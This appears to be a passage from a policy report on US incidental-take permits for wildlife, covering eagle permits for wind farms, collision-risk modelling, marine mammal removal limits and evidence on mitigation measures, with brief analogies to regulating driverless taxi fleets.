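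Center for Jobs' *U.S. to give 30-year wind farm permits; thousands of eagle deaths seen* reports that the Service raised the maximum permit term to 30 years in December 2013, as wind companies had asked. American Bird Conservancy and several birdwatchers sued, and in August 2015 Judge Lucy Koh, of the federal court in San Jose, set the longer term aside. The Service had skipped the NEPA review, calling the change merely administrative. Koh found that it had not justified doing so, but she did not decide that 30 years was too long.

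The Service therefore prepared a full environmental study and restored the 30-year term in December 2016, with a review at least every five years. It also required wind developers to survey eagles before construction. Few companies applied. The Associated Press reported that 34 permits in force in 2022 allowed companies to take 170 golden eagles. The Service's *Permits for Incidental Take of Eagles and Eagle Nests* (2024) acknowledged public comments that the five-year reviews had discouraged applicants by making a permit's future terms uncertain. More than two-thirds of the eagle permits the Service was issuing covered disturbance near bald eagle nests, such as from construction, rather than deaths.

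The 2024 rule removed the fixed reviews and added general permits. A general permit has standard conditions, and the operator certifies that it qualifies. The Service does not examine the site first. For a wind farm in the lower 48 states to qualify:

- every turbine must stand where eagles are scarce, according to maps that Cornell University's ornithologists build from birdwatchers' records;
- every turbine must be at least two miles from a golden eagle nest and 660 feet from a bald eagle nest.

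The Service estimated that more than 80 percent of existing land-based turbines in those states might qualify. An older wind farm that fails the test can ask the Service to confirm that it kills no more eagles than similar farms that pass.

Registration costs $1,000, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Eagle Incidental Take General Permit*, plus an administration fee, which is $10,000 for a large wind farm. The operator must also buy credits that pay for saving eagles elsewhere, remove things that attract eagles, such as roadkill, and train its staff to look for carcasses. The permit does not state how many eagles the operator may kill. If staff find three carcasses of one eagle species during the permit's five-year term, the operator must tell the Service and change how it runs the site. If they find a fourth, the operator can keep using the permit until it expires but cannot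 get another general permit.

Any power line operator qualifies, but it must meet heavier conditions. It must have plans for responding to collisions, electrocutions and shootings, and for rebuilding dangerous poles. During each five-year permit, an investor-owned utility must make 10 percent of the poles in its high-risk areas safe for eagles, while a public or cooperative utility must do the same for 7 percent. After an electrocution, the operator must normally fix 13 poles or half a mile of line.

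Wind farms in riskier places still need an individual permit. Simpler applications cost at least $18,000. The Service expects a moderately complex one to take 250 to 275 hours of staff time and bills the applicant for any time beyond that.

### Who holds an eagle permit, and the 2025 freeze

Far more wind farms have obtained general permits than had obtained individual ones. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Current Eagle Take General Permits* (2026) lists 224 permits for wind as of 6 August 2026, four of which start in 2027. Of these, 113 took effect in the first nine months, more than three times the number of permits in force in 2022. It lists only five for power lines, although every power line operator is eligible.

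Most wind farms still have no permit. The national turbine database, which the US Geological Survey helps to run, covers more than 1,500 wind projects. Even after accounting for individual and shared permits, well over a thousand of them probably operate without one. This is lawful unless they kill an eagle, and many are in places where eagles are rare. But the Service thinks most of the country's turbines could qualify, so ineligibility does not explain why most wind farms have no permit.

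In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop issuing approvals for wind projects pending a review, and the Service stopped registering wind farms for general permits. It continued to register other applicants, including two power companies in April and May. The Interior Department then began to enforce the eagle act more strictly, and on 4 August it told the Service to refer violations to its lawyers. Stevenson, Doyle and Storrow (2025), in *Interior demands eagle data from wind developers*, reported that four days later the Service asked permit holders for all the records their permits required, including those of dead eagles.

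According to National Law Review's *What to Watch for in 2026* (2026), wind and solar developers told a federal court that some companies had tried to get permits, learned that the Service was not processing applications, and then received enforcement notices for having no permit. They also said some penalties were for eagle deaths the companies had reported themselves. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but the Service's list shows the freeze itself.

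The developers sued on 23 December 2025, two weeks after another court had struck down the Interior Department's wider halt on wind approvals. The Service resumed registrations in mid-January 2026 without explanation and issued 34 wind permits in two weeks. In February, 15 wind farms belonging to MidAmerican Energy, an Iowa utility, gained coverage within three days. The Service was still running the programme in late August, when it published new conditions for simpler individual permits in *Specific Permit Conditions* (2026). By October, the administration was approving wind projects to gain support for a Senate permitting bill, according to Patteson's *Trump approves wind projects to win over Democrats on permitting reform* (2026).

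### Marine mammals: one activity or a whole fleet

The Marine Mammal Protection Act has separate systems for fishing and for other activities. A company planning a seismic survey for oil or an offshore wind farm applies for permission to take animals through a "specified activity" in a particular region. The agency must find that the activity will take only small numbers of animals and have a negligible impact on the species or stock (a regional population). It must also find that Alaska Native communities will still have enough animals to hunt. These tests are stricter than those of the Endangered Species Act, which allows more than negligible harm if it does not jeopardize the species. If the animals are endangered, the company needs approval under both laws.

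Originally the agency had to write a regulation for each activity, lasting up to five years, and then issue letters to the operators. It still does this where animals may die. In 1994 Congress added a quicker, one-year authorisation for work that will only disturb or slightly injure animals. The statute gives the agency 45 days to propose an authorisation, 30 days for public comment and 45 days to decide, but applicants usually have to allow longer.

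Commercial fishing was too scattered for this approach. Since 1994 the National Marine Fisheries Service has sorted fisheries each year into three groups by how often they kill or seriously injure marine mammals (frequently, occasionally or almost never). Vessel owners in the first two groups must register, which for most happens automatically when they get a fishing permit, and must carry a government observer if the agency asks. Every fishing crew must report any marine mammal it injures or kills within 48 hours of the end of the trip.

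The agency compares the total deaths in each stock across all fisheries with a limit for that stock, rather than giving each boat its own quota of dolphins. If the total is too high, it brings together fishers, scientists and conservationists to draft rules for the fisheries responsible. This covers thousands of small operators without a separate review of each, but it gives an individual skipper little reason to be more careful than the rules require. Incidental take of endangered marine mammals requires a further permit, which lasts up to three years and also covers the fishery as a whole.

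### Individual review or a standard permit

Individual review lets the Service fit a permit's conditions to the site. It can use several years of local data, ask an operator to stop particular turbines during migration, or accept a new technology that standard conditions do not mention. It can also refuse a permit. But each review takes weeks of staff time, and as the eagle programme shows, operators who find the process too slow or uncertain can run their turbines without a permit and accept a small risk of prosecution. The Service then learns little about the eagles they kill and receives no offsets for them.

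A general permit reaches more operators because they know the cost and conditions in advance, but the Service loses the chance to spot a bad site before eagles die there. The main safeguard is the eligibility test, which works only if operators apply it honestly. The Service expected to audit about 1 percent of general permits a year, or roughly two wind farms at present numbers, and some commenters on the rule asked for more audits. It adds up the permits' combined effect on a local eagle population only after issuing them, and only where it sees a concern.

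Simplicity is not enough to attract operators, as the power lines show. Registering is as easy for a utility as for a wind farm, but a utility that registers commits itself to decades of work on its poles, while a wind company mostly buys credits. Enforcement probably matters as well. Half of the wind registrations came in 2026, after the Interior Department began pursuing wind farms that lacked permits, although some of those companies had been waiting for the freeze to end. The number of permits is not evidence that eagles are better off, which depends on how well the offsets and the carcass searches work.

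Regulators can combine the two forms, as the 2024 rule does, by letting low-risk operators register and reviewing the rest. Fixed sites may be the wrong unit for permitting AI systems. A company that runs the same driving software in thousands of taxis is more like a fishing fleet than a wind farm, because a fault in the software could affect every car and a limit on each car would do little.

The 2025 freeze also showed that an agency can withhold a standard permit simply by not accepting registrations. In April 2024, before its registration website was ready, the Service used a method that would have made this harder. An operator could email a completed form, receive the standard conditions in reply, and have legal cover as long as it complied. If a statute granted cover as soon as the operator filed the form, without waiting for a reply, officials who disliked an industry would have to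 change the law or find a violation before taking away its permits.

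## Predicting the deaths and setting the limit

Before granting a wind farm an individual permit for eagle deaths, the Fish and Wildlife Service must predict how many eagles will die there and judge how many deaths the eagle population can bear. The predicted number goes into the permit, and the population's capacity for loss determines whether the Service may grant it. The Service does not predict the deaths at a wind farm with a general permit.

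### The eagle collision model

New, Bjerre and colleagues (2015), in *A Collision Risk Model to Predict Avian Fatalities at Wind Facilities*, set out the model that the Service uses. An eagle can hit a turbine only if it flies near one, so the model multiplies the time eagles spend near the turbines by the chance that a minute there ends in a death:

deaths per year = exposure rate × collision probability × hazardous volume and time

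| Term | What it measures | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | How much eagles fly over the site before construction | Eagle-minutes per hour per cubic kilometre | 0.3 |
| Collision probability | Deaths for each minute of expected eagle flight near a turbine | Deaths per eagle-minute | 0.006 |
| Hazardous volume and time | The space around the turbines, multiplied by the daylight hours in a year | Hours × cubic kilometres per year | 691 |

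An eagle-minute is one eagle flying for one minute no higher than 200 metres. Observers usually count eagle-minutes from fixed points, watching the air within 800 metres. The hazardous space around each turbine is a cylinder as wide as the rotor, reaching from the ground to 200 metres. The cylinder includes air that the blades never sweep, but it spares observers from judging exactly how high a distant bird is flying, which they do badly. The collision probability accounts for eagles that pass through the cylinder unharmed or avoid the turbines.

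The example is a wind farm of 100 turbines whose rotors have a radius of 50 metres, on a site with 4,400 hours of daylight a year:

1. Each cylinder contains π × 0.05² × 0.2 = 0.00157 cubic kilometres of air, so 100 of them contain 0.157.
2. Over 4,400 hours, this gives 0.157 × 4,400 = 691.
3. At 0.3 eagle-minutes per hour per cubic kilometre, eagles would spend 691 × 0.3 = 207 minutes a year in the hazardous space.
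4. At 0.006 deaths per minute, the turbines would kill 207 × 0.006 = 1.2 eagles a year.

The hours and cubic kilometres cancel, leaving eagles per year. The inputs are realistic for a fairly quiet site. Gedir, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated golden eagle mortality from wind turbines in the western United States*, divided the West into two zones by how many eagles birdwatchers report. The average exposure rate was 0.138 in the lower-risk zone and 1.557 in the higher-risk zone. At those rates, the same 100 turbines would kill about 0.6 eagles a year in the lower-risk zone and 6.5 in the higher-risk zone, so the choice of site can matter more than anything the operator does afterwards.

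### Starting from other sites and correcting with local data

Nobody knows the exposure rate or collision probability exactly, so the model uses a range of values for each, weighted by how likely they are. It starts with a "prior", a distribution drawn from other wind farms, and updates it with data from the site. This Bayesian update is easy to calculate here.

The original prior for golden eagle exposure is a gamma distribution with parameters 0.415 and 0.0472. Its mean is the first parameter divided by the second, or 8.79 eagle-minutes per hour per cubic kilometre. To update the prior, an analyst adds the eagle-minutes observed to the first parameter and the survey effort, in hours times cubic kilometres, to the second. At a wind farm in Converse County, Wyoming, observers recorded 103 eagle-minutes in 351 counts of 20 minutes each, an effort of 47.05. The updated mean is (0.415 + 103)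 ÷ (0.0472 + 47.05), or about 2.2.

The exposure prior has less weight than a single 20-minute count, so almost any survey will override it. Without a survey, the original prior would have predicted about 35 deaths a year in the worked example, high enough to give developers a good reason to send out observers.

The collision prior is harder to change. It is a beta distribution with parameters 2.31 and 396.69 and a mean of 0.0058, which is equivalent to having seen about 2.3 deaths in 399 eagle-minutes. The data came from only four wind farms, most of which had outdated turbines. A developer cannot update this prior before construction, because there are no collisions to observe until the turbines are built.

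For the 110 turbines in Wyoming, the model predicted 7.5 deaths a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.1 to 19.8. Searchers then looked for carcasses for two years. After correcting for carcasses the searchers probably missed, New and colleagues estimated about four deaths a year. Updating the collision prior with this result lowered the prediction to 4.8 and narrowed the interval to between 1.8 and 9.4.

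### Choosing how cautious to be

The Service sets a permit's limit at a single high number from the range. For golden eagles it uses the 80th percentile, which leaves a 20 percent chance that the true number is higher. In Wyoming the 80th percentile was 11 deaths a year before construction and 6.3 after the searches. If the worked example had the same ratio of 80th percentile to mean, the permit would allow about 1.8 eagle deaths a year, or nine over five years.

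Setting the limit at a high percentile of predicted deaths makes the operator pay for uncertainty, by offsetting deaths that probably will not happen. It also rewards monitoring, because better data usually lower both the authorised number and the cost of offsets. The wind industry objected that the practice was burdensome and inaccurate. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Updated Collision Risk Model Priors for Estimating Eagle Fatalities* (2021) kept the 80th percentile for golden eagles but moved to the 60th for bald eagles, whose numbers are growing. The Service had warned earlier that a lower percentile would mean raising the limits on more permits later. The percentile is a policy choice about who should bear the risk of error, and the Service deserves credit for making it openly.

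The Service probably could not do the same under section 7 of the Endangered Species Act, at least where the 2023 ruling for the lobster fishermen applies, because that ruling requires a best estimate.

### Comparing predictions with later counts

*Predicting Eagle Fatalities at Wind Facilities* (2016) is the largest published comparison of the model's predictions with the deaths estimated from carcass searches, and it covers 26 modern wind farms. Bay, Nasman and colleagues did the study for the consultancy Western EcoSystems Technology, with support from the American Wind and Wildlife Institute, a partnership of wind companies and conservation groups.

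With the original prior, the average prediction was too high by 0.46 deaths a year. At 18 of the 27 listed sites and phases, the estimate from the searches was zero, so any prediction above zero was too high. The prediction was too low at five of the other nine. At Combine Hills in Oregon, for example, the model predicted 0.39 deaths a year and the searches implied 1.68. The estimate from the searches exceeded the model's 80th percentile at four of the 27, or 15 percent, which is fairly close to the 20 percent that the Service accepts.

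Bay and colleagues proposed a new collision prior with a mean of 0.0029, half the original, and suggested setting permits at the 90th percentile to keep some caution. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service declined the proposal, explaining in *Updated Collision Risk Model Priors for Estimating Eagle Fatalities* (2018) that it had more data and that their method treated a search that found no carcasses as proof that no eagles had died. The Service is right about the method, because searchers miss carcasses, and counting every empty search as zero deaths will make turbines look safer than they are.

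The Service reviewed data sets from 419 wind farms, but only 61 met its criteria for golden eagle exposure and 21 for golden eagle collisions. In *Adaptive management to improve eagle conservation at terrestrial wind facilities*, New, Simonis and colleagues (2021) reported that the average for golden eagle exposure fell from 8.79 to 1.21, while the average collision probability barely changed, from 0.0058 to 0.0056. The Service had previously used the golden eagle figures for bald eagles, whose own averages were 3.19 for exposure and 0.0070 for collision probability.

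The model can also be checked, more roughly, for the whole West. Gedir and colleagues ran it for every turbine there and got a median of 113 golden eagle deaths in 2014 and 153 in 2018. Separately, researchers tracked eagles with transmitters, and at least two of the 16 that died in collisions of any kind had hit turbines. Applying that share to the estimated 611 collision deaths a year gives 76 turbine deaths a year. The two methods agree to within a factor of about two, but with only two known turbine deaths, that could be partly luck.

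A more basic criticism is that deaths may not rise in proportion to the number of eagles seen beforehand, as the model assumes. *Landscapes for Energy and Wildlife*, a study of golden eagle nesting habitat, cites research that found no relationship between bird counts before construction and later deaths. Ridges and prey can make one turbine far more dangerous than its neighbour, even when the same number of eagles fly near both. The model is therefore more reliable for a region than for a single wind farm, and a permit should not rely on the first prediction for 30 years. Searches for dead eagles in the first few years of operation are more useful than a longer survey before construction.

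### Jeopardy: a limit without a number

Under the Endangered Species Act, the Services may not authorise an action that would jeopardise a species. The regulations define this as an action expected to appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery by reducing its numbers, reproduction or distribution, but they give no figure for "appreciably". If biologists calculated that a project would raise a species' risk of extinction over 50 years from 10 to 11 percent, the Services would still have to decide whether that was too much.

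The number in an incidental take statement is therefore the take the Services expect from the project, having concluded that this much would not cause jeopardy, rather than the most the species could lose. A fishery that catches more turtles than its statement allows may not have endangered the species, but the responsible agency has to consult again because the prediction behind the approval was wrong.

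A good argument for leaving the number out is that the Act covers species as different as whales and beetles, many of which have no reliable count, let alone a known growth rate. A fixed percentage would be too strict for some and dangerous for others. But without a number, outsiders find it hard to tell how much more loss a species can withstand, and a single project seldom looks large enough to matter. That would help explain why Malcom and Li found no project stopped for jeopardy, though developers may also have redesigned the worst ones in advance.

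### Stand-ins for animals that nobody can count

Sometimes the Services cannot state the take as a number of animals. Nobody can count the butterflies that a bulldozer crushes, or the young salmon that die when a construction crew muddies a stream. In such cases the Services may use a stand-in, which the regulations call a surrogate. This may be an area of habitat, a condition such as the cloudiness of the water, or the losses of a similar species that is easier to count. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Services must:

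- describe the causal link between the stand-in and the take;
- explain why counting individual animals is impractical;
- set a clear standard for deciding when the project has exceeded the limit.

The last condition matters most. In *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Allen* (2007), a federal appeals court rejected a statement that allowed timber sales to take all the spotted owls associated with the forest to be logged. The loggers could not have exceeded this limit without logging more than the project allowed, so it would never have triggered a review. A useful stand-in must be able to exceed its limit even when the project is carried out as approved. The cloudiness of a stream meets this test, because a careless crew can raise it above the limit while building exactly the bridge described in the application.

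Even a good stand-in measures the cause of harm, not the harm itself. If the assumed link between them is wrong, an operator can stay within its limit while far more animals die than expected. Habitat area has also been less useful as a stand-in since September 2026. Acreage cannot represent take where the Services no longer count habitat destruction as take, although the rule on stand-ins was still in force in August.

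### Marine mammals: "negligible impact" and "small numbers"

For activities such as seismic surveys and offshore construction, regulations under the Marine Mammal Protection Act treat an impact as negligible if it cannot reasonably be expected to harm the stock by lowering its yearly rates of survival or recruitment (the addition of young animals). Because the test concerns the whole stock, disturbing a thousand dolphins for an hour may be negligible, while killing three whales from a tiny stock is not. Applying the test still takes a lot of judgment, because scientists seldom know how a disturbance in June affects births the following year.

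The agency must apply the "small numbers" test separately from the negligible impact test. The National Marine Fisheries Service generally considers the number small if an activity takes no more than a third of a stock, so one survey could disturb more than 3,000 whales from a stock of 10,000. Critics find it odd to call a third of a population small. The limit is easier to defend for brief disturbance than it would be for deaths, which are assessed under the negligible impact test and, in practice, with the calculation described next.

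### Potential biological removal

In 1994 Congress gave the agency a formula for how many marine mammals people may remove from a stock each year, not counting natural deaths, while still letting it reach or keep its optimum size:

potential biological removal = minimum population × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor

For a stock with a minimum population of 10,000, a maximum growth rate of 4 percent and a recovery factor of 0.5, the limit is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 100 animals a year.

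The reason for halving the growth rate comes from a standard model of population growth. Suppose a habitat can support K animals and the stock currently has N. With plenty of room, the stock grows at its maximum rate, R. As it fills the habitat, food runs short and growth slows, so that the yearly increase is:

R × N × (1 − N/K)

The increase is zero when N equals K and largest when N is half of K, where it is half of R times N. If people remove R/2 of the stock every year, it will settle at half of K, because it grows faster than people remove animals when it is smaller than that and more slowly when it is larger. Half of K is the most productive size in this model, and the law treats the range from the most productive size up to K as the optimum.

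Each term also contains some caution:

- **Minimum population.** The agency does not use its best estimate of the stock. It uses the 20th percentile, so there is about an 80 percent chance that the real number is higher. A survey that gave 12,000 animals with an uncertainty (coefficient of variation) of 22 percent would yield a minimum of 10,000. If the uncertainty were 80 percent, the minimum would be about 6,600 and the limit would drop from 100 to 66.
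- **Half the maximum growth rate.** Where nobody has measured a stock's growth, the agency assumes 4 percent for whales and dolphins and 12 percent for seals and sea lions. Many marine mammals are probably most productive above half of K. In that case, removing half the maximum rate would leave the stock larger than its most productive size.
- **Recovery factor.** This is 0.1 for endangered stocks, usually 0.5 for threatened stocks or those of unknown status, and up to 1 for healthy ones. With a factor of 0.5, the stock in the model would settle at three quarters of K instead of half. With 0.1, it would settle at 95 percent, and recovery would be almost as fast as if people killed none.

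In the 1990s, Paul Wade, a biologist at the agency, ran simulations of the formula to find a minimum population estimate that would give badly depleted stocks a 95 percent chance of recovering to their most productive size within a century. The 20th percentile met this goal. The recovery factor of 0.5 allows for errors that the simulations could not capture, such as unreported deaths.

The formula is attractive because it needs only one measured quantity, a population estimate, and because it sets a lower limit when less is known. But it doesn't work without a recent survey. The agency has generally regarded estimates more than eight years old as unreliable and listed the limit as undetermined, so some of the least studied stocks have no numerical limit. For very small stocks, the limit can be less than one death a year, as it is for the North Atlantic right whale, and people kill more right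 whales than that.

### Eagles: regional and local limits

The eagle act requires permits to be compatible with preserving eagles. Under the Service's interpretation, which it calls the "preservation standard," breeding populations must stay stable or grow in each of several large regions (eagle management units), and local populations must persist throughout each species' range.

The regional limits for bald eagles leave a lot of room for permitted deaths. The limit for golden eagles is zero unless the operator offsets the deaths, because the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the population cannot sustain any more losses caused by people. Golden eagles in the lower 48 states might already be declining, according to the Service's *Eagle Rule Revision Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement*.

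The local check covers eagles within 109 miles of a project for golden eagles and 86 miles for bald eagles, based on how far young eagles typically move before they breed. The Service normally tries to keep authorised deaths below 5 percent of this local population a year. If 500 golden eagles lived within 109 miles, the permits affecting them could together allow about 25 deaths a year. Without this check, wind farms could kill all the eagles in one valley while deaths across the region stayed within its limit.

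Millsap, Zimmerman and colleagues (2022), in *Age-specific survival rates, causes of death, and allowable take of golden eagles*, calculated how many deaths the western population can sustain. Their method is close to potential biological removal, but they estimated births, survival and population size together, from aerial surveys, birdwatchers' counts, leg bands and transmitters. The transmitters were important because they led researchers to dead eagles that nobody would have found by chance.

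Millsap and colleagues estimated a population of about 31,800 eagles that had been stable for decades. They calculated that people could take about 2,227 a year while keeping the population stable, with an interval from 708 to 4,182, and put the actual take at 2,572. This estimate falls well inside the interval, so it does not prove that people are killing too many eagles, and the stable population suggests that any excess was small. They concluded, reasonably, that further deaths may not be sustainable unless someone offsets them.

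### Many small permits, one population

Suppose the limit for a stock of 10,000 animals is 100 deaths a year, and 40 operators each apply to kill four. Each would kill 0.04 percent of the stock, which would probably seem insignificant, but together they would kill 160. A regulator who judges applications one at a time will approve all of them unless someone keeps a running total.

The marine mammal law comes closest to doing this for fishing. The agency compares total deaths across all fisheries with a limit called potential biological removal, and uses the same limit to sort fisheries into their three groups. Where total deaths are more than a tenth of the limit, a fishery that causes deaths equal to at least half of the limit goes into the most heavily regulated group, and one that causes 1 percent of the limit or less goes into the least regulated. A small operator therefore has few duties,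 but the deaths it causes still count toward the total. The accounting is weaker for seismic surveys and construction because the agency applies the small numbers test to each authorisation separately, so several surveys in one year could each disturb just under a third of the same stock.

The Endangered Species Act relies on the "environmental baseline", which is the condition of the species after the effects of other activities. It includes the expected effects of federal projects that have been through consultation. Every biological opinion starts from this baseline, which in principle captures all of these effects but sets no limit on their total. Each loss that the Services approve becomes part of the starting point for the next opinion, so a species can decline through a series of projects without any one of them causing jeopardy.

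The eagle programme limits total deaths at the regional and local levels. The general permit is its weak point, because the Service checks the combined effect only after registration. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act has no limit of either kind, because the permit that might have included one never came into force.

Counting permits or turbines can also mislead. Gedir and colleagues found that the number of turbines in the West rose by only 26 percent between 2013 and 2024, while the hazardous volume around them rose by 171 percent because companies had built bigger machines. They estimated that golden eagle deaths at turbines rose from 110 to 270 a year, with a wide interval of 72 to 877 for 2024. Predicting deaths for the whole landscape is one way to keep track of the total. *A balanced solution to the cumulative threat of industrialized wind farm development*, a study of cinereous vultures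 in south-eastern Europe, treated all the operating and planned wind farms in each conservation zone as one.

Counting all deaths toward one limit also raises a question of fairness. According to Millsap and colleagues, shooting kills about 670 golden eagles a year in the West and poisoning about 427. These deaths use up much of what the population can bear, and a wind company that applies for a permit finds no allowable deaths left and has to pay for an offset. The company has a fair complaint, but an agency that left out illegal deaths would set the limit too high for the actual population. The agency can ease the burden only by catching more shooters or by letting operators pay to reduce deaths from other causes.

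### A population that can absorb some loss

This step works only if the population can withstand some deaths and scientists can estimate roughly how many. When people remove a few animals from a healthy stock, the survivors have more food and territory, so they breed better and replace the lost animals. Potential biological removal is an estimate of how many deaths a population can make up for in this way. For right whales that number is close to zero, and a permit can allow deaths only if the operator offsets them. Where nobody has measured it, as with many insects, the agency relies on judgment or uses acres of habitat instead.

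Neither condition holds for people injured by AI systems. Other births do not make up for a cyclist's death, and no regulator would use a city's population growth to calculate how many cyclists it could lose each year. The method of prediction is easier to transfer. A regulator could multiply the miles that a fleet of driverless taxis will drive by the chance of an injury per mile. It could first estimate that chance from other fleets' data, then update it with the fleet's own record and choose a cautious percentile. The limit would have to come from another source, such as the number of people that human drivers injure over the same distance.

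## Avoiding, reducing and offsetting the deaths

A permit holder must first avoid the deaths it can, then reduce the rest, and finally compensate for those that remain by saving or producing animals elsewhere. Restani, Soltau and Sherman (2021) describe how the Fish and Wildlife Service applies this order to eagles. Compensation comes last because it is the least certain. Not building a turbine on a ridge that eagles use prevents the deaths it would have caused there, while the benefit of an offset depends on an estimate of how many deaths would otherwise have happened elsewhere.

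### How hard the operator must try

Each law sets its own standard of effort:

| Law | Effort required | Offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Endangered Species Act, section 10 | Minimise and mitigate "to the maximum extent practicable" | Count as mitigation |
| Endangered Species Act, section 7 | "Reasonable and prudent measures" that make only minor changes to the project | Allowed since 2024 |
| Eagle act, individual permit | All practicable measures to avoid and reduce deaths | Required for golden eagles |
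| Marine Mammal Protection Act, surveys and construction | "Least practicable adverse impact" | Not generally required |
| Marine Mammal Protection Act, fishing | Where a stock needs a reduction plan, below potential biological removal in six months and close to zero in five years | Not required |
| Migratory Bird Treaty Act | None, since there is no permit | None |

"Practicable" allows for cost and available technology, so most of these standards depend on what the operator can afford. In 2016, two federal appeals courts disagreed about how much the standards demand. In *Union Neighbors United v. Jewell*, a citizens' group argued that an Ohio wind company could afford to stop its turbines more often when endangered Indiana bats were flying. The court deferred to the Fish and Wildlife Service's view that a company whose plan fully offsets the deaths need not reduce them further. But it faulted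 the Service for not studying a feasible alternative that would kill fewer bats. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Pritzker*, a case about Navy sonar, the other court held that the National Marine Fisheries Service must require the least practicable harm even where the effect on the population is already negligible.

The Ohio ruling lets a company go almost straight to offsetting deaths, which makes sense only if the offsets are as reliable as the reductions they replace. The ruling may not last, because it relied on the kind of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright*.

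### Siting

Choosing a different site is the simplest way to avoid deaths, but it is the hardest to test because nobody can build the same wind farm at two sites and compare them. The evidence comes mostly from models. The eagle collision model, for example, predicts about a tenth as many deaths in the West's lower-risk zone as in its higher-risk one. Operators can also avoid deaths by limiting when turbines run, as Beech Ridge had to do when it could run its new turbines only in winter.

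### Stopping turbines for eagles

Once the turbines are up, an operator can stop them when a bird approaches. At 13 wind farms in southern Spain, observers on the ground watched for griffon vultures and telephoned the control room. De Lucas and colleagues (2012) reported that vulture deaths halved and that the wind farms lost only 0.07 percent of their output.

IdentiFlight, a commercial camera system, does the same job automatically. At the Top of the World wind farm in Wyoming, it monitored two cylinders of airspace around each turbine, with radii of 150 and 350 metres. The turbine always stopped if an object classed as an eagle with at least 90 percent confidence entered the inner cylinder. Between 150 and 350 metres, the system used the bird's speed and direction to estimate how soon it would reach the turbine, and stopped the turbine if that time was below a set limit, at first 10 seconds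 and later 15.

*Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2021) compared eagle deaths at a wind farm before and after a camera system was installed with deaths at a farm about 15 kilometres away that had no cameras. It reported an 82 percent reduction (interval 75 to 89 percent). McClure (2021) also noted that the system markedly increased the number of shutdowns, so the company generated less electricity.

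Huso and Dalthorp (2023), two statisticians at the US Geological Survey, disputed the result in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*. They objected that the study compared four years of data with a single year afterwards, ignored how much deaths vary from year to year, and left out seven of 42 reported eagle deaths. They estimated a 50 percent reduction, with an interval from an 89 percent reduction to a 159 percent increase. McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2023) replied in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations, and disregards realities* that the omitted carcasses lay outside the search areas or were found by chance, and that Huso and Dalthorp had ignored the comparison site.

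The better evidence is a second analysis by the original team, McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2022), in *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment*. They dropped the installation period, added data from 2020 and compared 66 turbines of the same model at each site. After correcting for carcasses that searchers missed, they estimated these deaths per year:

| | Before | After |
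|---|---|---|
| Site with cameras | 4.48 | 1.54 |
| Comparison site | 1.84 | 3.92 |

Deaths at the comparison site roughly doubled. Without cameras, the other site would have had 4.48 × (3.92 ÷ 1.84) = 9.5 deaths a year if deaths there had risen by the same proportion. The actual rate of 1.54 is about 85 percent lower, with an interval of 12 to 100 percent.

Much of that effect comes from the comparison site. Without that comparison, the reduction is 66 percent, from 4.48 to 1.54. The rise at the comparison site is based on four carcasses, and searchers visited less often in the second period, every 56 days instead of every 30, with a break during the pandemic. The cameras probably save eagles, since the team estimated a 97 percent chance of a real relative decline. But an agency that wrote "85 percent" into a permit would be using a figure from one wind farm and about 17 months of data.

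### Bats and painted blades

Trials with bats give clearer results, because more bats die and operators can switch the measure being tested on and off. Many bats fly on calm nights, when turbines generate little power, so an operator can raise the cut-in speed (the wind speed at which a turbine starts generating) and keep the blades almost still below it.

Arnett, Huso and colleagues (2011) tested this at the Casselman wind farm in Pennsylvania. Each night they randomly assigned 12 turbines to start at wind speeds of 3.5 (the normal setting), 5.0 or 6.5 metres per second, and searchers looked for carcasses every day. Over two years, the higher settings reduced nightly bat deaths by 44 to 93 percent and annual output by at most 1 percent. Because the settings moved from turbine to turbine, a dangerous turbine could not distort the result as a dangerous year might have in Wyoming. Later trials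 at other North American sites found that starting at 5.0 metres per second reduced deaths by around 60 percent on average.

On the Norwegian island of Smøla, where turbines kill white-tailed eagles, May and colleagues (2020) painted one blade black on each of four turbines. The black blade is meant to break up the blur that three white blades make at speed. Bird deaths fell by more than 70 percent relative to four unpainted neighbours. In the three and a half years after painting, searchers found six dead birds at the painted turbines and 18 at the unpainted ones. Painting is cheap and doesn't reduce electricity output, but eight turbines at one site are too few for a regulator to judge how well it would work elsewhere, and the estimate depends on a rise in deaths at the comparison turbines, as in Wyoming.

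### Turtles in trawls

A shrimp trawler can drown turtles that swim into its net. A turtle excluder device is a metal grid across the net that lets shrimp through and guides turtles to an escape opening. The National Marine Fisheries Service approves a design only if at least 97 percent of turtles escape in tests.

Results at sea were more modest. Crowder and colleagues (1995) estimated that the devices reduced the number of dead turtles washing up in South Carolina by about 44 percent. This is not directly comparable with the 97 percent figure, since turtles also wash up dead for other reasons. But some crews did not use the devices properly, and the openings were too small for many adult loggerheads, so in 2003 the agency required larger ones. A permit that assumed the devices were 97 percent effective would have allowed many more deaths than expected.

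### The Alaska longline fishery

In Alaska, a measure to reduce seabird deaths that worked in trials also worked across a whole fleet. Longline boats there catch cod, sablefish and other fish on lines that sink to the seabed. Seabirds dive for the bait as the line goes out, get hooked and drown. From 1993 to 1999 the fleet killed about 16,000 seabirds a year.

Most of the birds were common species, but a few were short-tailed albatrosses, which ornithologists had once thought extinct. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Short-tailed Albatross Proposed for Endangered Status Within The United States* (1998) put the world population at about 1,000. The fishery's incidental take statement under section 7 at first allowed one albatross death a year, and later six in two years. According to the report on the trials, *Solutions to seabird bycatch in Alaska's demersal longline fisheries*, four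 of the six were for boats fishing for cod, sablefish and similar species, and two were for halibut boats. A seventh death would reopen consultation and could interrupt or close a fishery worth $300 million a year.

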